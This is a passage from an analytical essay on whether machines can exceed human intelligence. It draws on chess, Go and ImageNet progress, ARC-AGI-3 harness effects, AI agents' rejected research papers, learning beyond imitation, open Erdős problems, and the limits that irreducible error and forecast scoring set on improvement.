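Program A is better than the accountant at all three tasks, so economists would say that it dominates the accountant. We don't need to know how much each task matters, or whether five marks for errors are worth more than five marks for reassurance, because any weights give the same answer unless they are all zero.

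Program B beats the accountant on two tasks and loses on one, so which of them scores higher overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the tasks count equally, the accountant averages 80 and the program 79.3. If deductions count double, the accountant still averages 80, but the program averages 84.3. Pinker and Kelly could fairly say that there is no fact about which of the two is smarter, but they couldn't say the same about Program A and the accountant, at least for this job.

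In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admits that he has no definition of superintelligence and uses a comparison of this kind instead. He imagines a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. It would match Einstein at everything and beat him wherever time matters. Pinker objects that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about parts of quantum physics, and he thought that only a world government could save humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that the machine would be superintelligent in every field, but it would still match or beat the original Einstein at everything. Aaronson also imagines fast copies of other great minds for the other fields.

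In their later exchange, Aaronson asks what happens when devices can do everything important that we can, but much better. Pinker considers this a fantasy, like Superman. In an interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023* (2023), he says that we will "probably always" have devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others. Kelly also predicts that no one entity will do everything better than we do, and points out that 200 years of industry haven't produced a machine that beats an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from AI.

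These are predictions about what engineers will build, and they don't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A machine can be ahead of people in a hundred dimensions, although that is harder than being ahead in one. If a machine had an independent 99 per cent chance of beating people at each of 1,000 tasks, its chance of beating them at all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. The chance would be much higher if there were a strong general factor among machines, because results on different tasks would then be correlated.

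Kelly's prediction is also weaker than it looks, because "one entity" can have many parts. Suppose each task has a program that does it better than people. Adding a program that passes every request to the right specialist would give users what looks like a single machine that beats people at all of the tasks. Pinker asks who would want such a thing, when nobody cares whether the best driver is also a good babysitter. Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked the same about combining talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations in one device. But a collection of programs that each beat people at one skill may still fail at work that requires several skills at once, such as running a hospital.

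Dominance has to be defined relative to a list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's. A person will always do better than any machine in an environment that rewards only doing exactly what she would do. A sceptic can therefore always find tasks that people do better than machines, but those tasks matter only if someone cares about them.

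Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill us all, but their argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, answers no. It says animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans can "blow chimpanzees out of the water", and a similar gap could open between machines and us.

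The comparison with chimpanzees works well against Kelly, because people don't strictly dominate them. In an experiment in Kyoto, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen, though people who practised the task later caught up. Nobody thinks that the fate of chimpanzees depended on that result. People are far ahead at language, planning and making tools, and these abilities gave them control of the forests. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would describe this as a difference in power, which they distinguish from intelligence.)

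The example can't show that there is room for a similar gap above us. *If Anyone Builds It* bases that claim on the limitations of biological brains, and admits that machines may meet bottlenecks and plateaus of their own. The critics of a single scale give no reason to expect those plateaus at the human level. If abilities are separate, a plateau at that level would need a separate explanation for each one, and machines have already passed us in chess and arithmetic.

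## Do machines slow down when they reach the human range?

Progress could stall near the human level for practical reasons, even on tasks where much better performance is possible. The human range on a task runs from the weakest people who can do it at all to the best in the world. Machines have crossed that range on several tasks, so we can check how long they took and whether they slowed down.

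### From the village idiot to Einstein

The human range may be narrow, which is one reason to expect machines to cross it quickly. In everyday life we deal only with other people, so intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein crowded together near the left end. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and Yudkowsky thinks the difference in design between them is tiny compared with that between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

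If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that took decades to reach the village idiot's level of intelligence might pass Einstein's almost immediately. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an extreme version, in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the researcher Katja Grace (2015) says she thinks this reasoning is wrong. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building a car, and you infer that once it keeps up with the slowest of them it will soon keep up with the fastest. But the slow ones may be fast cars with broken fuel tanks. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon because somebody has already done the hard work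 of designing a fast car, and nobody has done that work for yours.

People may differ in intelligence partly because some carry more harmful mutations than others. Such mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them. If they cause much of the variation in intelligence, we would see a wide spread of ability whether better minds were easy or hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. Machines have long been more capable than a dead brain, but this was not taken as a sign that they would soon surpass a living one.

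Grace's objection removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that they will cross it slowly. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's post, looks for evidence of that in how much human performance varies. It cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. The best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

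These ratios show that small differences in design can go with large differences in results. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about brains and Hofstadter about what brains achieve. We can't infer from either distance how much work it would take engineers to get a machine from one end of the human range to the other.

### The least capable species that could do it

Another argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level comes from evolution. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well adapted to it.

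Suppose a civilisation requires some minimum of intelligence, and our ancestors approached it slowly, over millions of years. Once they reached it, they went from farming to computers in about 12,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have made them much more intelligent. People should therefore be only slightly above the minimum, just as the first animals to leave the water were presumably bad at walking.

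The history of farming doesn't quite fit this account. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico began to farm independently, within a few thousand years of one another, long after their populations had separated. It would be a strange coincidence if each had crossed the same mental threshold at about the same time. More probably, their common ancestors already had the ability, and something else delayed farming, such as the unstable climate of the last ice age. So people may have been above the minimum intelligence needed to farm when they started, though perhaps not by much, since even 100,000 years is short for evolution.

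Intelligence may also not have been the last requirement our ancestors met. The blog post *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* discusses two animals that became intelligent separately from us. Commenters point out that dolphins have no limb for delicate work, so they could hardly build complex tools, and that octopuses die after mating, so they can't pass a culture on to their young. If hands and teaching are rarer than intelligence, a species could rise well above the minimum intelligence required before it had everything else it needed.

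Even if Bostrom is right, his argument doesn't show how far intelligence can rise above the human level. The distance could be large or small. Slate Star Codex suggests that if evolution produced people from something like a chimpanzee in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. That is suggestive, but engineers may not have found the design that evolution was scaling up.

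### Builders, opponents and judges

There are at least three reasons why machines might slow down near the human level in particular.

Machines may slow down near the human level because their builders are human, and improving a mind may get harder as it approaches the intelligence of the people working on it. If so, the human level isn't special in itself, and Martian engineers would see their machines slow down near the Martian level instead. But builders don't have to be better than their machine at its task. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. They only needed to tell which version of the program played better.

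People may also be the strongest opponents available. A program that learns by playing against people learns less and less once it wins every game. In games, programmers have solved this by letting a program play against copies of itself, which improve as fast as it does.

Judging is harder to replace. A computer can check who won a game or whether a program runs, but usually a person has to decide whether an essay is insightful or a research question is worth asking. If the judges can't tell very good work from slightly better work, they can't reward the improvement. (Many systems also learn from human writing, which might keep them close to the level of the writers.)

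### Forty-nine years of chess

After her post on rocket cars, Grace wrote *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), which looks at how long machines had actually taken to cross the human range. She considered this more straightforward evidence. AI Impacts later collected dates for several tasks.

The chess figures are the most detailed. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, Magnus Carlsen's best, as the human record. A program from 1957 had a rating of about 800, and Rybka reached 2902 in 2006.

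AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of the crossing of the human range to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end date, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a contest in which programs get five guesses to name the object in a photograph. According to AI Impacts (2020), machines took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the strategy video game StarCraft.

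| Task | Beginner level | At or above the best human measured | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The chess rating for 1957 comes from a graph with no stated source, and the crossing took 40 years instead of 49 if it ended with Deep Blue's victory. The ImageNet figure depends on very few people. The beginner level is the median score of five volunteers, 81 per cent correct. The "best human" was one trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1 per cent, and nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice.

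Still, machines took decades to cross the human range in board games, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cross it almost instantly. This may be partly because beginners are close to the worst possible players. The 1957 program was the first that could play a complete game of chess, so machines entered the human range as soon as they could play at all. A range that starts at the bottom of the scale takes a long time to cross, even if human brains are very similar.

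Machines can also take a long time to cross the human range without slowing down. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which was 656 points higher than in 2006, a gain of 47 a year. Progress continued at about the same speed after machines had passed the best human. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for the leading program of 1984. If the lists are comparable, machines gained about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from then to 2006, so they improved fastest in the upper part of the human range.

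A reader of Slate Star Codex explains why chess progress might be so steady. Early programs mostly tried every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each additional move multiplied the work, but computers were getting faster by a constant factor every few years, so the programs could look one move further ahead at regular intervals. If this is right, the 49 years reflect the growth of computing power more than the distance between a beginner and a champion.

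Progress in computer Go sped up as programs overtook the best human players. As late as 1997, a leading program needed a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A version from October 2017 that learned only by playing itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. That score corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, although games between similar programs can exaggerate how much better one would do against people.

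The time a field takes to cross the human range also differs from the time a single system takes. Researchers spent decades finding the method behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, but the system then taught itself chess and Go to a superhuman level within hours or days. A contributor to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* leaves such cases out of the crossing times, because other programs had reached the level of a weak human player decades earlier, but concedes that AlphaZero may be the better guide to how quickly a very general new system would pass through the human range.

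### Games without instructions

Machines have improved much faster on recent tests of general reasoning than they did at chess. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI agent to adapt to new interactive environments. These environments are small puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid.

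Human testers have solved all the games in ARC-AGI-3, though this doesn't show how many a typical person would solve. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $26,000.

That figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize used its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, suited to OpenAI's system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model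 keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed its history when it became too long. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

ARC Prize needs to use the same harness for every company to compare their models fairly. For a comparison with people, it makes more sense to let the machine keep its memory, since the people kept theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol was rather like one of Grace's broken rocket cars, in that it already had the ability to solve the games but needed a small repair to use it. In 2015 Grace thought it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it, yet something close to that happened, at least on this test.

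ARC-AGI-3 gives no sign that machines paused partway through the human range, but because the test has a maximum score, it can't show what happens above that range.

### How a test can make progress look slow

Progress can appear to slow near the human level if a test's maximum score is close to that level. The best ImageNet program had an error rate of 28.2 per cent in 2010, 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. The average annual improvement fell from 6.5 percentage points to 3.6 as machines approached the trained annotator, but an error rate of 4.5 per cent can't fall by another 10 points. Sarah Constantin (2017) made this point in *performance trends in ai* when she corrected her own claim that image recognition was slowing down. She found that improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady on a logarithmic scale of errors, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.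 By the figures above, machines took about 2.3 years to halve their errors between 2010 and 2012, and about 1.7 years between 2012 and 2015.

Once a system gets nearly everything on a test right, its score is a poor measure of how good it is. Suppose one program makes a mistake on one question in a thousand and another on one question in a million. On a test of 100 questions, the first gets full marks about 90 per cent of the time and the second almost always. They will usually get the same score, although the second is a thousand times more reliable. Also, if 2 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 98 per cent and will seem to have stalled.

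Chess ratings avoid this because they have no maximum. Progress in draughts did reach a limit in 2007, when researchers proved that both sides can always secure a draw. The game's rules set that limit, and machines reached it 13 years after they had matched the best human.

### Good on average

Slate Star Codex suggests that another reason machines seem to spend so long at the human level is that they can be better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. In 2017, self-driving cars already had faster reactions than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice and with animals running into the road. Overall, they were somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best, and they seemed to have stalled there.

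Suppose a job requires ten skills, and machines cross the human range in each of them in only three years but start on a new skill every three years. They will then take 30 years to cross the range in all ten. After 15 years, they will be better than anyone at five skills and worse than a beginner at the other five. Their average performance will look human, although they are not at the human level in any skill.

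The post's writer is still surprised that the average lands within the human range so often. One reader answers that we hold contests between people and computers only when both have a chance. Nobody organises a match at filling in spreadsheets or charming voters. If so, the contests we remember are a biased sample, which makes it look as if machines tend to stay at the human level.

The latest systems remain what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligences. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, while scoring poorly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. In December 2026, thezvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

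PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports other results from November. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and a Google robotics system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. AI Impacts had once described robots as fumbling and slow by human standards and expected no quick improvement. These results suggest that progress continued into late 2026, but without scores for people doing the same work, we can't tell whether they fall within the human range.

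### Two rejected papers

In 2026, machines were still worse than the best people at scientific research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents could search the internet, but the papers' answers weren't online.

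The original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote complete papers, with human help on only a few matters, such as a software bug and passwords. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

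The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which rejected every version in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could speed up progress, because developers could train systems to satisfy it. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether this reviewer can tell good work from bad or would reject anything.

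This fits the idea that machines slow down where progress depends on human judgement. In the same paper, Kirgis and colleagues list AI systems that beat experts at research tasks that are scored automatically, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Human judges of research are slower and less consistent than automatic scoring. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

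Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the result probably wasn't specific to one system. But OpenAI has released stronger models since. The comparison was also demanding, because the agents had six days to work on questions that the specialists had spent months on, and most adults could not have run even one of the experiments.

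## Does learning from people cap a machine at human level?

The systems that wrote the two rejected papers started out, like other large language models, by learning to predict text that people had written. Some sceptics see a ceiling in this:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write.
2. The best possible result is a perfect imitation of people.
3. A perfect imitation of people is no more capable than they are.
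4. So a language model can't surpass the people who wrote its training text.

The first premise describes only part of how companies now train models, and the other two are doubtful even for a model trained solely on human text.

### Predicting and writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) replies that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

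Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model can predict the result only if it has learned something about how the world works. Predicting people's mistakes is also different from making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to reproduce your errors on stage, although she wouldn't make them herself.

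So training continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. But a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that we can't infer much from what training rewards about what a model with limited size and data will achieve. Another points out that a perfect predictor would still produce human text, since continuing a mediocre essay with a brilliant paragraph would be a prediction error. Yudkowsky's reply therefore removes the ceiling on what a model might learn, but it doesn't explain how to get better-than-human answers from it.

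The same discussion includes LeCun's argument for a different limit. A model writes one piece of a word at a time, and each piece takes it a little further from the human text it learned from. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen is off the board, it treats this as true and makes worse mistakes later. A commenter replies that people make such slips too, but notice and correct them. Models can also do this to some extent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models check their work and backtrack before any training aimed at reasoning.

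### Averaging out errors

A student can beat all of its teachers if the teachers make different mistakes. Suppose that 101 independent experts each answer yes/no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them are right, and the number rarely falls below 51, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A student that learned the most common answer to each question would do equally well.

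Voting removes the experts' errors only if those errors are independent, or nearly so. It reinforces mistakes that most of them share. If a popular misconception leaves each expert only 40 per cent likely to be right about some question, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or a list of rules, and learned only to predict the next character of the record. One learned from players rated no higher than 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. (Lichess ratings aren't comparable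 with Carlsen's 2882, and 1500 is what the site gives newcomers to start with.)

These gains appeared only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely move. Suppose 60 per cent of players find the right move in a position and the rest blunder. A model that chooses moves in proportion to their probability also blunders 40 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model can't beat the best player it learned from. A model that always plays the most likely move in effect takes a majority vote, so it never blunders in this position. Compared with the proportional method, a very low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average across positions, and by more than five in some.

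The third model failed to surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Players' moves in common positions did vary less when the data included stronger players. Removing players' errors won't reveal an idea that none of them understands. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

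### Combining what different people know

A model can also learn from people who each know something different. Suppose five experts answer questions with ten possible answers. Each expert knows the answers to a different fifth of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 28 per cent overall. But if the training data contain enough answers to each question, the right answer appears 28 per cent of the time and each wrong one only 8 per cent, so a model that always gives the most common answer gets every question right.

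People answering questions outside their field tend to repeat the same popular errors, so a model has to learn whose answers to rely on. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which averages out errors, and skill generalization, which takes a model beyond what any of its experts could do. In their experiments, simulated experts each knew part of a network of facts, and more diverse data helped the model surpass those experts.

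Swanson found a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome by reading two separate literatures. A language model is trained on far more literatures than he read, which is a good reason to expect it to know more than any individual. But everything it combines is already somewhere in humanity's writing.

### Learning from outcomes

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. It knew the rules and began by playing at random against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. The program searched ahead from those suggestions, which usually produced a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger. After millions of games, AlphaGo Zero easily beat the version that had defeated Ke Jie.

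DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn.

Companies now use outcomes to improve language models that have already learned from human text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, but the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and gets eight tries, all eight will fail 99 per cent of the time.

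### New ability or better reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives language models new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning, using pass@k. Under this measure, a model passes if at least one of its k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that is right 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of passing in 256 attempts.

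Yue and colleagues found that models trained by learning from outcomes did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a large base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read a base model's successful attempts at 25 arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that a model could solve more problems after learning to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, so in their experiments imitation added abilities but learning from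 outcomes did not.

Later results support this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a method by Karan and Du (2025) that nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark without any further training, by favouring answers to which the base model already gave a high probability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

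On the other side, Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. They taught a model separate ways of transforming strings of letters, but not how to apply one transformation to the result of another. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a project called ProRL also found that prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed even after many attempts.

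*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on chains of algebra problems. After a model had seen two-part examples, reinforcement learning enabled it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it made no progress, although it could do every part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on individual mathematical skills after training, but they nearly always failed when a problem required two skills together. On most problems that called for a new strategy, they scored close to zero.

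Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes finds a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more common. If it knows all the parts of a solution but never puts them together, it earns no reward to learn from. If it lacks some of the parts, it probably needs to learn them in another way first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every part still failed to improve, but a modest number of examples that combined the parts was enough to start learning. Qu's explanation accounts for much of the disagreement, though not obviously for Yuan's model, which had seen no combined examples.

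The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without an error about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes all 20 without an error 82 per cent of the time. Better reliability could let a model finish work it almost never finished before, even if it learned no new kind of step.

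Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is what the base model can produce, which is not necessarily the limit of what people can produce. Given enough attempts, a base model might write a proof that no person has written, and a proof-checking program could find it among the failed attempts.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest test of the imitation argument, because there is no human answer to copy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. He wanted problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

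Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

One of the five problems, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best construction known before Astra's result, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that there is no such fixed fraction, because the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as you like if n is large enough.

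Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. These later solutions came from outside the fixed test, so they don't give a success rate. The test scores may understate what models can do, because a proof in Lean can be far longer than one for human readers. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

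Astra can't have memorised its solutions, because nobody had published any, but it may have learned the techniques from people. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often rearrange known ideas, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new one. The same is true of proofs by people. Bloom understood the disproof of the 1931 problem well enough to restate it in a form he found more natural. The result therefore counts against a ceiling on performance, at least for some problems specialists had failed to solve, but not against the claim that people can understand whatever a machine can.

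### Where there is nothing to check against

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. They also describe First Proof, a project that judges novelty and clarity as well as correctness. It needed 30 expert referees for 39 AI submissions, and it will need referees again for every new system.

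*SARL* (2026) calls this dependence on checkable answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". One way around it is to learn from human preferences, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

The raters' random errors need not hold the model back, because a majority vote removes most of them. But if the raters all mistake confidence for insight, more ratings will only teach the model to sound confident. More raters also won't help if the two answers being compared are so good that each rater can do no better than chance at picking the better one. A model can therefore exceed the judgement of any single rater and still be limited by human judgement.

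Other tasks have outcomes that arrive too slowly or too rarely to learn much from. An adviser who tells a client to sell the family business may wait ten years to see how the sale turned out, and will never see what would have happened without it. A tax program, by contrast, can learn from thousands of claims that the tax office has accepted or rejected.

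## On which tasks are people already close to the best possible?

If a set of accounts contains only one deduction and the accountant has found it, no tax program can do better, however intelligent. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Machines can surpass people by a wide margin only where headroom is large.

### Easy tasks and unpredictable ones

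Some tasks have no headroom because they are easy. In noughts and crosses there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a bright child can learn never to lose. A superintelligence that played her would draw every game. (It might beat careless players more often than she does, by steering them towards positions where mistakes are likely.)

Other tasks leave little room for improvement because the result is a matter of chance. Nobody can predict tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. The error that even the best possible predictor would make is called irreducible error.

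It can be hard to tell how much of an error is irreducible. In the late 1970s a group of physics students, including Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, timed a roulette ball and wheel with a computer hidden in a shoe, and could predict roughly where the ball would land. Much of what looks like chance to a gambler at the table comes from lacking those measurements and calculations.

Chaos is one reason better measurements eventually stop helping. A chaotic system follows fixed laws, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would then halve the starting error about ten times and extend the forecast by about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, better measurements gain less time, because errors about a single gust or cloud grow much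 faster than errors about a storm. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each further halving would therefore gain less time than the one before. If the first halving gained a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter of a day, and so on, all the halvings together could never gain more than two days.

Weather forecasts become random beyond a limit of about 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times. For a particular day two months from now, a person who looks up the average weather for that time of year already predicts about as well as any machine could.

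### What a perfect forecaster would score

Weather forecasters and political forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is p and the forecast is q, the score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise. The expected score is

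p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is a penalty for the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.21. One who says 0.8 has an expected score of 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. The forecaster who says 0.8 has therefore made three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing, and even a perfect machine could lower her expected score by only 0.01.

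Even a real difference of this size is hard to detect. It would take about 340 such independent events for the expected difference between the two forecasters to reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a contest of 99 events, the worse forecaster would win about one time in eight.

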